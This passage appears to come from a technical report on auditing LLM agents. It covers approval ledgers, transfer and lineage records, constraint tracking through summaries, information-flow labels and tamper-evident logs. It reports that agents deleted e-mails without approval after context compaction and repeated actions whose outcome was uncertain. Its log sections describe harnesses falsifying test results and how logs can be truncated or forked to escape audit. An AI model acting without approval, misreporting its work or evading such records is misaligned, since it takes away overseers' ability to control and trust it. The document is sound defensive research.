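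Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* and call the problem semantic replay. In their 10,152 runs where the outcome of an action was uncertain, agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. A system that tracked only which tokens had been used issued a new one every time.

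Their remedy is a stored record of the approval itself. It contains the action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the action may run, *b*. A repeated request under the same confirmation leads back to the existing record and does not create another permission. Each permitted execution then passes through three states:

- **Issued:** the execution is available, and the user can still revoke it.
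- **Prepared:** one request has claimed it, and the ledger has saved that fact before anyone contacts the bank.
- **Committed:** the bank has returned a receipt, and the ledger has checked it.

If the reply gets lost, the agent retries with the same key, and the bank recognises the key and returns the earlier result without making another transfer. Writing *N* for the number of executions at each stage, the design ensures that

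*N*effect ≤ *N*admitted ≤ *N*issued ≤ *b*.

The first inequality depends on the bank recognising the key. If the bank ignores it, the ledger can limit how many executions begin but cannot prevent a duplicate transfer after a lost reply. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the software in 12,000 tests and found no duplicate effects as long as the receiving service recognised the key. An ordinary server that kept the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the stored count, not from a special kind of token.

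The same ledger also records the order of a permission's revocation and an action's preparation, so an auditor can tell which came first without comparing two clocks. If the revocation came first, the action cannot start, but an action already prepared may still finish.

An ordinary log of token identifiers would not show that the second transfer exceeded the permitted number, because each transfer would have its own valid token. The log also needs the identifier of the confirmation, the number of executions it permits and the state of each execution. The same records are needed for reading if a company gives an agent permission to open a sensitive file only once.

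The system also has to recognise when two differently worded requests mean the same action. Xu and colleagues used rules written for each tool to reduce the share of equivalent requests that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%. Zhou and Zhang note that after a timeout an agent may split a request or switch to another tool, which makes a repeat harder to recognise. They also recommend keeping a record of any execution whose outcome is unknown, because the service may have completed it.

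Companies can differ in whether they count failed attempts. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) deducts an execution before the tool runs, so a failed attempt still uses up the permission. An auditor who sees a count of one needs to know whether it means one attempt or one success.

Widening a permission during a run can block a sequence of actions that was previously allowed. In an example from Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second, so it can delete A and then B. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. Because the system uses the first permission that fits, deleting A now uses up the first permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can delete A again but not B. To reconstruct this, an auditor needs to know which permission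 each call used and what that permission covered at the time.

### When the user changes part of the instruction

Users often revise only part of a request. An agent that keeps every earlier approval may act on an outdated one, but discarding them all means asking the user again about things that haven't changed. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by dividing an instruction into linked parts, each with its own version number.

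In one example, a user books flights for passengers A and B and then changes B's travel date. The system invalidates the old date and everything that depends on it, including the flight it had selected for B, but A's approval remains valid. If B's new flight costs $120 and the user had set a $100 limit for B, the system asks the user only about that limit.

Before sending a call, the system compares the version of each part of the user's instruction it relied on with the current version. If any part has changed, the system withholds the call and checks again. The list of parts and versions would also help an auditor, because it shows exactly which parts each call depended on.

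Wang and colleagues tested the method on airline and retail tasks with three models and simulated users. The number of tasks with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8 out of 492. They also built a test that deliberately changed permissions and facts. A system that reused old approvals without checking versions completed 25% of cases safely. A system that cancelled all earlier authority after each change made no unsafe changes, but completed only 37.5% of cases. The selective method, with the same limit of four questions to the user, completed 91.7% safely.

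Their experiments concern bookings, refunds and similar changes, but the same structure could apply to reading. Suppose that at 10:16 Maria tells the assistant to leave her mailbox out of the briefing. Her permission for mailbox searches would end, along with any queued search that depended on it, but the assistant could still use the CRM. A paragraph it had already drafted from her e-mail should also become unavailable. That works only if someone has specified that the paragraph depends on the mailbox. Otherwise, the paragraph would pass the system's version check and still be treated as permitted.

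## Following restricted content after it has been read

Lineage, which service logs don't contain, is the recorded chain from a source document to the summaries, memories, messages and actions derived from it. The link between Maria's mailbox and the paragraph drafted from it is one example.

Suppose the assistant opens Heron file 8841 at 10:06, while Maria is still on the team, and finds this sentence: "Brandt Clinics: 10% off all centrifuges if they sign by 31 January." At 10:23 it e-mails Ben Adler, a service engineer who has never been on the Heron team: "Brandt will pay a tenth less, provided the contract is done before February." Company policy L-1 lets an agent send text derived from a Heron file only to current members of the Heron team, so the e-mail breaks the policy. But the drive's log shows one permitted read, and the mail system's log shows an ordinary message to a colleague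 with no attachment.

Searching outgoing mail for the file's wording would probably miss the leak, because neither the figure nor the date appears in its original form. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that pattern matching misses reworded content and that similarity scores fail on short or restructured text. It proposes using a language model to compare the text an agent sends with the protected records. This can catch the leak, but it doesn't show how the sentence got from the file to the e-mail.

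### A record for every transfer

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness write a record whenever it moves content between the prompt, the session's history, the agent's long-term memory and the outside world. They distinguish eight kinds of transfer. The last column of the table shows how each kind applies to restricted content.

| Transfer | What happens | How a restriction can get lost |
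|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool's result enters the prompt | The result arrives without a label |
| Context assembly | Stored memories and rule files enter the prompt | A memory comes back after access to its source has ended |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older turns | The summary omits the label or a user's instruction |
| Memory write | Text from the run goes into memory | The entry does not identify its source |
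| Consolidation | The harness merges memories | The merged entry keeps the claim and drops the source |
| Delegation | A task and some context go to another agent | The other agent gets the text without its restriction |
| Action | Text leaves in a tool call, such as an e-mail | Nothing compares the recipient with the label |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Discarded text survives in a memory or a cache |

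The cache in the last row belongs to the inference server, the machine that runs the model. The server can keep its working data for text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which the server kept this data from an abandoned attempt. In 25 of 63 cases, the retained data changed a protected decision, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request.

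Every transfer produces a record with the same groups of fields:

- **Transfer:** its type, step, session and time, and a hash of the previous record, which helps to reveal missing entries.
- **Authority:** the component that acted, the principal responsible, and the approval or permission in force, with the number of times the agent has used it.
- **Inputs:** the identifier, hash and labels of each piece of text that went in.
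- **Outputs:** the same details for each piece that came out, with a pointer to the full text if the company keeps it.
- **Checks:** each check and its result, whether it needed a language model, and the user's instructions still in force.
- **Saved state:** for actions and rollbacks, the identifiers of the relevant snapshots and of the server's cache.

Each piece of text has a confidentiality label, which limits who may read it, and an integrity label, which indicates how far to trust its source. L-1 depends on the confidentiality label.

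The identifiers link one stage to the next. Hashes can't do this because a reworded sentence has an unrelated hash, but an auditor can use them to check that the text now stored under an identifier is the text the harness handled at the time.

### One sentence on its way to an e-mail

With these records, an auditor could follow the discount through Maria's run. The values are hypothetical.

| Time | Transfer | Input | Output | The sentence at this point |
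|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:06:10 | Observation | File 8841, version 12 | Segment 31 | "Brandt Clinics: 10% off all centrifuges if they sign by 31 January." |
| 10:09:40 | Compaction | Segments 12 to 40 | Summary 41 | "Brandt discount: 10% if signed in January" |
| 10:10:05 | Memory write | Summary 41 | Memory 7 | "Brandt gets 10% off until the end of January" |
| 10:20:00 | Context assembly | Memory 7 | Segment 58 | Unchanged |
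| 10:21:15 | Delegation to a writing agent | Segment 58 | Task 2 | "Tell Ben about the 10% discount and its deadline" |
| 10:22:40 | Result of the delegation | Task 2 | Draft 63 | "Brandt will pay a tenth less, provided the contract is done before February." |
| 10:23:30 | Action | Draft 63 | E-mail to Ben | Unchanged |

The auditor starts with the e-mail and works back through the identifiers to file 8841. Every record on the way should contain the label "Heron team only". If summary 41 has the label and memory 7 does not, the harness dropped it when writing to memory. If draft 63 still has the label, the fault is in the check before sending.

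The label should refer to the Heron team list rather than contain a copy of the names. A copy made at 10:06 would still include Maria at 10:20, and the harness would put memory 7 back into her assistant's prompt.

The chain doesn't prove that the discount came from the file. The harness made summary 41 from 29 segments, and the record does not show which of them supplied which sentence. If the summary also contained directions to Brandt's car park, an e-mail with those directions would trace back to Heron too. A path in the lineage therefore shows only that restricted text could have reached the message, and someone has to compare the texts and check whether another segment contained the same terms. If the records are complete, the absence of a path rules out copying by any of the recorded routes. The company can therefore support a claim about L-1 by showing that no path leads from a Heron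 file to a message outside the team.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest ways to narrow the path when sources differ in trust, such as summarising their turns separately or recording the source of each claim. The same methods would work for sources that differ in confidentiality.

### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built recording software for all eight transfers and tested it on 240 runs of several steps each. Half the runs were harmless. Each of the other 120 contained a planted fault, with 20 runs for each of six kinds:

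- hidden instructions with a forged source
- user constraints that a summary had dropped
- merged memories that had lost the limits of their source
- approvals used again after a rollback
- rollbacks that left old data on the inference server
- sub-agents that broke limits on their permissions or on labelled content

They compared four kinds of record:

| Record | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
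|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard tracing spans (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, checks without a language model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The log of tool calls revealed 20 of the 120 faults, and the full record revealed 118. The standard spans revealed slightly more faults than the tool calls but also led to false alarms on 42 runs, because they leave out approvals and approved actions therefore looked unauthorised. The checks that didn't use a language model missed ten faults, all of them user constraints lost through paraphrasing.

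Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields and measured how often they could still trace a fault to the exact step where it began. The share fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the identifiers, hashes and labels of inputs and outputs, to 65.0% without the authority and cache fields, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after rewriting. These figures cover only locating faults and do not show how many faults the reduced records would have detected.

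The main weakness of the test is that Shah and Kathrotia injected the faults into their own middleware. They had designed the record's fields with such faults in mind, and the two comparison logs lacked many of those fields, so a large gap was likely. None of the six kinds of fault is simply a confidential sentence passing through a summary into an e-mail. The 98.3% therefore does not estimate how many real leaks the record would catch, and Shah and Kathrotia call for wider tests with live models. The poor result for tool-call logs is easier to generalise, because these logs have no entries for summaries or merged memories, and later analysis cannot recover the missing entries.

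The records are small and quick to produce. They averaged 524 bytes, and the software took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds to produce one, or 82 microseconds for a summary. A check that uses a language model adds a model call each time.

### Instructions that summaries drop

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the prompt approaches that limit, the harness replaces older turns with a summary. The summary can omit a restriction even if the harness labels every document correctly, because some restrictions exist only in the conversation. For example, Maria might have written at 10:01, "Keep the discount out of anything you send."

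Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what happens to such instructions when the harness summarises the conversation. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest which e-mails to delete from an inbox, and told it not to act until they said so. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions. After the summary, they sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted e-mails without approval in 30 of the 100.

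The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 75 sessions that lost it, 28 ended in unauthorised deletions, compared with two of the 25 that kept it. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13, so the loss explains much of the problem but not all of it.

In a larger test on chats, tool-using agents and long research tasks, the summarisers kept 17% of user constraints on average. Results varied greatly, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping between 6.7% and 98%. Wang and colleagues also tested the summarisers on 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, and none kept more than 28.6%. The summarisers kept many more constraints from shorter conversations, about 90% in one collection when the text was a tenth as long. The largest commercial models were too expensive to include,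 so newer agents may do better.

Their remedy uses a small model that reads only the user's messages and maintains a separate list of constraints. The harness adds this list after each summary, so the constraints don't depend on the summariser. The list contained more than 90% of the constraints in all three settings, and models that received it chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of test questions.

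The list also shows an auditor which instructions were in force before each summary. Shah and Kathrotia include it among the checks in their record, along with the instructions that survived. Without the list, an auditor who finds the discount in Ben's e-mail can't tell whether the model ignored Maria's instruction or no longer had it after 10:09.

### Memories that lose their source

An agent's memory can outlast the run, so a restriction lost from memory may affect work weeks later. Ding and colleagues propose that stored information should keep a record of its origin whenever it is rewritten, and that its permitted scope should never widen. Current memory systems often fail to keep this record of origin.

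Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of conversations to test this. In one conversation of each pair, the user said something directly, such as that they lived in Seattle. In the other, the same statement came from a source the user had never endorsed, such as a third party's report. If the memory in both cases is "The user lives in Seattle", the agent will treat the report as the user's own word in a later task and may update the user's profile, a problem they call authority collapse.

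Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations tested, which paired seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing products, with seven models. The remaining combination stored none of the unendorsed statements. On average, the systems omitted 74% of these statements, stored 17.8% with too much authority, and stored 8.2% with the proper limits. About two thirds of the statements they stored therefore lost the limits of their source.

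Describing a memory's source in its text reduced prohibited actions only a little. Zhan and colleagues found that models took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases when memories had no source, and in 40.5% when the text described the source. Adding a separate label that stated what the memory could authorise, without changing the text, lowered the figure to 5.8%. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, labels that a model assigned automatically reduced unauthorised actions from 59 of 350 to none. Authorised tasks succeeded as often as before.

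The experiment measured authority to act on a statement, not who could read it. A confidentiality label goes through the same rewriting, so it seems likely to get lost in the same way, but this experiment can't show how often. Maria's company should therefore store "Heron team only" in a separate field of memory 7, where the model that rewrites the text can't drop it.

### Labels that follow the text and spread too far

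Some systems use labels to block a message before it is sent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels messages, tool results and the arguments of tool calls, and refuses any call that would break the policy.

A confidentiality label in FIDES can be the set of people allowed to read a text. When the agent combines several texts, only people allowed to read all of them may read the result. If *R*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*, then

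*R*(result) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ),

and the agent may send the result to a group *G* only if *G* ⊆ *R*(result). Suppose that at 10:07 Maria, Priya and Tomas may read the Heron file, while Maria and Ben may read a certain e-mail thread. Only Maria may read a summary of both, so FIDES would block an e-mail of it to Ben. *APPA* (2026) combines readers in the same way and keeps a separate list of sources that have no label yet, which prevents a missing label from being treated as "public".

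Restricted content is hard to track once it passes through a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that conventional software can label individual variables or files, whereas a language model processes its context as a stream of tokens that may combine several sources. FIDES therefore gives the model's reply the combined label of everything in the prompt. This is safe, but it restricts more than necessary. Once file 8841 is in the prompt, even "The call is at three" inherits the Heron label, and the assistant can't send it to Ben.

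This problem is known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulator without a language model and tasks of 20 tool calls. In one arrangement, five agents passed information through a central coordinator. When four of the calls were sensitive, the share of calls labelled sensitive was about five percentage points higher than in an ideal arrangement where agents communicated only when the task required it. Using more agents reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But more agents also meant more connections to monitor, and no arrangement prevented the spread entirely.

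When Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the strictest label of any source in the conversation, unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but fewer authorised tasks were completed. Excessive marking also makes an audit harder, because if almost every message carries the Heron label, the label no longer helps anyone find the few that contain Heron prices.

FIDES reduces the spread by keeping restricted results out of the prompt. It stores each one in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can then tell a tool to save the variable's contents in a Heron folder without reading them. If it needs a fact from the file, a second model with no tools can answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, and the company's policy may restrict it less than free text. On the AgentDojo tests, with the policies enforced, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than a simpler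 labelling agent when both used OpenAI's o1 model. For an auditor, a record that file 8841 stayed in a variable is good evidence that the main model didn't paraphrase it.

Some messages will still need an exception, called declassification, which is a controlled release of specific restricted information. For example, Heron's manager might decide to let Ben learn the discount. The audit record should include who made the decision, the exact text released and the permitted recipients. Otherwise an auditor who sees the label disappear can't tell an authorised release from a fault.

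Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES tracks copied data but does not prevent indirect flows, in which restricted content affects what the agent decides to do. For example, the assistant might read about the discount and invite the finance director to the afternoon call because discounts of 10% need the director's approval. The invitation contains no Heron text, but sending it reveals something about the file. *SPA* (2026) covers this case by giving an action the restrictions of any data that determined whether it ran. Costa and colleagues consider full protection of this kind too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible write after the agent had read something secret.

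### Why one run cannot show that a file had no effect

The strictest version of L-1 would require that the Heron file have no effect on what Ben receives. Computer scientists call this noninterference, which means that what people without access can observe must not depend on the restricted information.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why this differs from access control. A trace is the sequence of states in one run of a system. An auditor can check access control within a single trace by comparing each operation with the requester's rights at that moment, which is how the company checks D-2. Noninterference depends on how the system would have behaved in a different run with different secrets. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on whole sets of traces a hyperproperty.

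They give an example with two small programs and a policy that a program's possible outputs must not depend on a secret bit. The first program outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, and nothing determines in advance which. It meets the policy because its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. The second program always outputs the secret bit, which breaks the policy. If the secret is 1 and the log shows an output of 1, either program could have produced that log. As with the two versions of Maria's Tuesday, the record doesn't show whether the policy was met, even though this time the log of inputs and outputs is complete.

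Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, sets out a simple form of the requirement, called observational determinism. For every pair of possible runs *t* and *t*′,

public(*t*) = public(*t*′) implies visible(*t*) = visible(*t*′),

where public(*t*) is the unrestricted input and visible(*t*) is everything an outsider can observe. Two runs with the same public input and different visible results are enough to refute it. Any number of matching pairs falls short of a proof, because the formula covers every possible content of the secret file. Some versions that allow for chance are harder still. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) notes that for such requirements no finite observation of the system allows a verdict either way, unless the observer knows more about how the system works.

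### Running the task again with a different document

The auditor gets the second trace from a paired run. The auditor restarts the task from its state just before 10:06 and runs it twice with the same model version, settings, prompts and recorded tool results, changing only file 8841. Altering a detail in the file is a cleaner test than removing the file, because without it the assistant might notice that prices are missing and search elsewhere. One version could offer 10% off until 31 January, and the other 15% off until 31 March.

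If the terms in Ben's e-mail change with the file, from 10% to 15% and from February to April, they came from the file. If both e-mails mention 10%, the assistant must have found the figure somewhere else, perhaps in Maria's mailbox, and the path through summary 41 was misleading. A paired run can also reveal an indirect flow, where the file affects the assistant's actions even though no text is copied. For example, the assistant might invite the finance director only when the discount is 15%.

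One pair of runs is rarely enough, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a form of noninterference for programs that call language models, and it states its guarantee in terms of probabilities for this reason. The auditor should likewise run each version many times and compare how often each result occurs.

If the true frequency of the discount were 14%, there would still be about a 5% chance that it appeared in none of 20 independent replays, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out a frequency of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 replays without the discount. Even then, the result holds only for the versions of the file that the auditor tried.

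The replays may also differ from the recorded run. If the altered file leads the assistant to make a search it did not make on the Tuesday, there is no recorded result to return, and the auditor needs a test copy of the drive. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model version by then. The auditor can invent both discounts, though, so the test does not require access to the real Heron prices as long as the other inputs contain none of them.

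## Detecting missing and altered records

An auditor who traces the discount from file 8841 to Ben's e-mail depends on every record along the way. Somebody may have changed one of those records after the run, or the harness may never have written one. Records have integrity if nobody has altered, removed or reordered them, and they are complete if every relevant action produced an entry. Zhao and colleagues keep the two properties apart because a valid signature does not show that the records are complete, as the law firm's fourth e-mail illustrated.

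### A hash chain of four entries

In a hash chain, each entry has a hash that depends on its own content and on the hash of the entry before it. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry and *h*ᵢ is its hash, then

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. The system has to write entries in a fixed format, because even an extra space would change the hash.

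Suppose the harness chained four entries from the run in which the search index was slow to load Maria's removal. The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:06:00, read file 8841, success | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:14:20, search, returned a passage from file 8841 | 7c1e | b20d |
| 3 | 10:15:05, read file 8841, refused | b20d | 49fa |
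| 4 | 10:22:30, e-mail to Brandt Clinics, file 8841 attached | 49fa | e673 |

Entry 2 shows the breach of D-2. Someone who wanted to hide it might change "8841" to "5120", a file that Maria could still open. The auditor would detect the edit by recomputing the hash of entry 2 and getting 91c4 instead of b20d. If the editor had also replaced b20d with 91c4 in entry 2, the hash would no longer match entry 3, which still contains b20d as its previous hash. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also breaks the links between entries.

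An editor who can rewrite the whole log could recompute entries 3 and 4 as well, since anyone can calculate SHA-256. The new chain would have no broken links, but its last hash would no longer be e673. The auditor can detect this only if they have a copy of the original last hash or if the log is signed with a key that the editor doesn't have.

Losing entry 4 is harder to detect. The other three entries still pass every check, because none of them refers to entry 4. They are identical to the log as it stood at 10:16, and their numbers run from 1 to 3 without a gap. The auditor would find the search that broke D-2 but not the e-mail that broke E-3. A crash that erases the last few seconds of a log has the same effect as a deliberate deletion.

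### Merkle trees and checkpoints

A Merkle tree combines many entries into one hash in a way that makes single entries quick to check. For the four entries above, the system hashes each entry, giving *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes them in pairs and hashes the two results together:

root = H(H(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ H(*c* ‖ *d*)).

To check that entry 2 belongs to the log, the auditor needs only that entry, the hash *a*, the combined hash of *c* and *d*, and the root. For 100,000 entries, 17 such hashes are enough. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, timed a prototype that logs policy decisions. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking one record against it took about 4 microseconds.

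A root stored next to the log gives little protection, because whoever rewrites the log can rewrite the root too. The company therefore needs to give another party checkpoints, each containing the number of entries so far and the latest hash or root. If the auditor had received the checkpoint "4 entries, e673" at 10:23, neither a shortened log nor a recomputed one would match it. If the latest checkpoint was "3 entries, 49fa", the loss of entry 4 would go unnoticed.

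Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested this with a program that checks and logs the tool calls of two coding agents. The log had 600 entries, and an outside party held checkpoints taken at entries 200 and 400. Zhou cut the log to 350 entries and, separately, to 550. Both shortened logs passed the program's own check. The checkpoint at entry 400 exposed the cut to 350 but not the cut to 550, which removed only entries newer than the checkpoint.

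More frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries unprotected, provided the checkpoints reach the other party. Zhou's program prepares checkpoints, but the company has to send them. If Maria's company sent one to its auditor every minute, about a minute of entries would be unprotected, or more if the connection failed.

Checkpoints also help detect a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log and shows a different one to each auditor. Each version is internally consistent, so, as Beshane notes, the auditors can discover the fork only by comparing their latest hashes or using an outside witness.

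A signed statement can be false even if its signature is valid. Zhou made signed receipts in which one detail, such as the decision or the tool's name, disagreed with the log entry the receipt referred to. The checking program accepted five of these contradictions because it verified the signature without comparing the details. It rejected all five after Zhou added the comparisons.

Another fault was in the code that prepares Codex's calls before hashing. It joined a command's arguments with spaces, so the single argument "a b" and the two arguments "a" and "b" produced the same hash, even though the command printed different text in the two cases. No later check can recover this distinction, because the program discarded it before calculating the hash.

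### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these methods in the Agent Flight Recorder, whose fields appeared in the comparison of published lists. It chains every event and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100. It then hashes each batch's root *M*ₜ together with the previous result:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches the remaining records. The recorder publishes each *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, which serves as the outside party. The blockchain receives only hashes, so the events stay private.

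They tested four attacks at ten positions each in a log of 10,000 events. The positions included the last two events, where a chain gives the least protection. The table shows the share of attacks that each version of the recorder detected.

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With blockchain checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
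| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

None of the versions raised a false alarm. The chain missed both the edit and the deletion of the last event, for the same reason as with entry 4. The Merkle tree caught both because it already contained that event's hash. The 10,000 events divide exactly into batches of 100, so the last event was in a finished batch. The tree would not have protected an event in an unfinished batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that once an attacker has taken over the machine, detecting a cut at the end of the log requires a copy stored elsewhere.

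The full recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. It therefore added roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, and the extra bytes came mostly from its more detailed fields. These figures come from artificial workloads, though 38 events from real coding runs showed a similar pattern. Closing a batch took longer, about 30 milliseconds, mainly because the recorder had to prepare the blockchain transaction.

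Publishing the checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. Using batches of 10 would raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23 but, at one event per second, would shorten the unprotected period from 100 seconds to 10. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain only for parties that have not agreed on a neutral record-keeper in advance. Maria's company and its auditor can agree on one, so a timestamping service would be enough.

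The design protects only the events that reach the recorder, and guaranteeing a complete record is explicitly not one of its goals. After an attacker takes over the machine, new entries may also be false when they are written.

### When the harness writes a false log

Dai and colleagues tested what a hash chain can show when the harness is at fault. They added a chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then changed the function that saves the model's replies. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph at the end that the model had not written, reporting that the model had rerun the tests and they had all passed.

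In the 28 runs mentioned earlier, the chain stayed valid because aider had calculated it over the false log. Dai and colleagues also kept a log outside aider. One program, placed between aider and the model, recorded every request and reply, and another recorded the processes aider started and the files it changed. Comparing this log with aider's own exposed all 28 faults and raised no alarm on 28 unaltered aider logs.

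This test was easy because they knew what they had planted. For a harder test, they settled the comparison rules before making 84 new runs with a different model and three harnesses. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its search for invented or changed text raised no false alarms on the 84 original logs.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for the second log. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked readers which logs had been changed. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply but also 5 of 13 faithful ones.

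The location of the outside log determines which faults it can expose. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues made a harness change any failed test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the harness's log. The record of traffic with the model therefore contained the same false result as the harness's log. The record of processes still held the test program's original exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. For Maria's assistant, the drive's log serves the same purpose as the record of processes. If the harness altered a search result before passing it to the model, a record of the model's traffic would contain only the altered version.

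The company that runs the outside log could rewrite it too, so a copy held by someone else is useful. Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their outside log exactly. Checkpoints of the harness's own log cannot replace such a copy. By the earlier proof, they cannot support a claim if the harness selected which entries to submit.

### Saving the record before answering

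Log entries can also be lost without any tampering. Suppose the policy decision point allows a read and answers the harness while the log entry is still only in memory. If the machine crashes before the entry is saved, the assistant can read the file, but no record of the decision survives. Beshane points out that no system that answers before saving the record can guarantee that the record will survive a crash.

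Many systems answer a request before they have stored the record of it. According to Shaw, the policy engine Open Policy Agent keeps its decision log in memory, uploads it periodically and drops the oldest entries if the memory fills up. Shaw also cites a company's language model gateway whose first background logging queue lost data in production without warning.

Shaw's decision point adds each decision to a hash chain in a database before answering. If it cannot save the entry, it returns an error instead of a decision.

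Shaw sent the decision point 30 requests per second for 75 seconds at a time. Between the 20th and 40th second, Shaw typically crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected one of the components the decision point depended on, or filled the log's storage. In other runs, Shaw killed the decision point three times. Five of the 70 runs had no fault, and there were five runs for each kind of fault. The program that sent the requests kept its own list of the answers, so Shaw could compare that list with the chain afterwards.

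Of the 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 received an error and 1,668 received no answer. The chain contained every decision that a client had received, with no duplicates and no unrequested decisions.

This result is meaningful only if the comparison can detect a loss, which the five crashes with the weaker database setting tested. That setting confirms an entry before it is on disk. Each crash lost at least one decision, seven in total, and clients had received all seven within a fraction of a second of the crash. The chains did not show these losses, but checking against the client's own list did, much as a checkpoint would have.

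Shaw built both the system and the comparison, ran all the tests on one laptop, and did not test a power cut or a dishonest administrator. The absence of losses in five runs per fault is good evidence about the design, but it doesn't rule out rare failures.

### What it costs to wait

In Beshane's prototype, waiting for each record to be written to disk reduced the rate from 27,193 to about 242 requests per second and raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The prototype gives each client a signed receipt showing whether the record was already on disk, so a company that chooses the faster mode can at least tell which decisions it might lose in a crash.

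Shaw's complete system was slower. One customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second, ranging from 19.4 to 63.9 over five repetitions, and 99% of the answers arrived within half a second. The chain limits the speed because each entry needs the hash of the previous one, so the system has to add entries one at a time. Customers with separate chains don't have to wait for each other, and four customers together completed about three times as many decisions as one.

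Each new entry blocked the chain for about 13 milliseconds, only about 2.5 of which were spent waiting for the disk. Most of the rest went on exchanges with the database and preparing the entry. The weaker setting gave practically the same rate, 59.6 decisions per second, so a company that used it with a similar system would risk losing records for almost no gain.

Distance from the database matters more. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange with it, only about one decision per second reached the clients. A single assistant like Maria's needs far fewer than 58 decisions per second, but a company with thousands of agents on one chain would have to divide the chain or save several entries at once. Shaw suggests both changes but has not tested them.

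### Why a recorded decision may not have run

Saving first has the opposite weakness, because the chain can contain an "allow" for a call that may never have run, as the unanswered and late decisions in Shaw's runs showed. Nearly half of the late decisions came from runs in which a cache failed, because the decision point waited for the cache to respond before deciding without it.

In another case, the database saved an "allow" just before it crashed. The decision point lost its connection before receiving the confirmation, so it returned an error. The chain therefore contains permission for a call that a cautious client would not have made. No protocol can remove this uncertainty completely, because a failure can always occur between saving an entry and delivering the answer over a network.

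Shaw proposes that the client send its deadline with each request, so that the decision point can refuse once the deadline has passed. This would reduce the number of late decisions in the chain but not eliminate them.

### Failing closed or failing open

Someone must decide in advance what the agent does when the decision point can't save a record. The harness can refuse the call, which is called failing closed, or fail open and let the call go ahead without a decision. In Shaw's system, a client that fails open first writes a gap marker to its own disk to show that a call ran without a decision.

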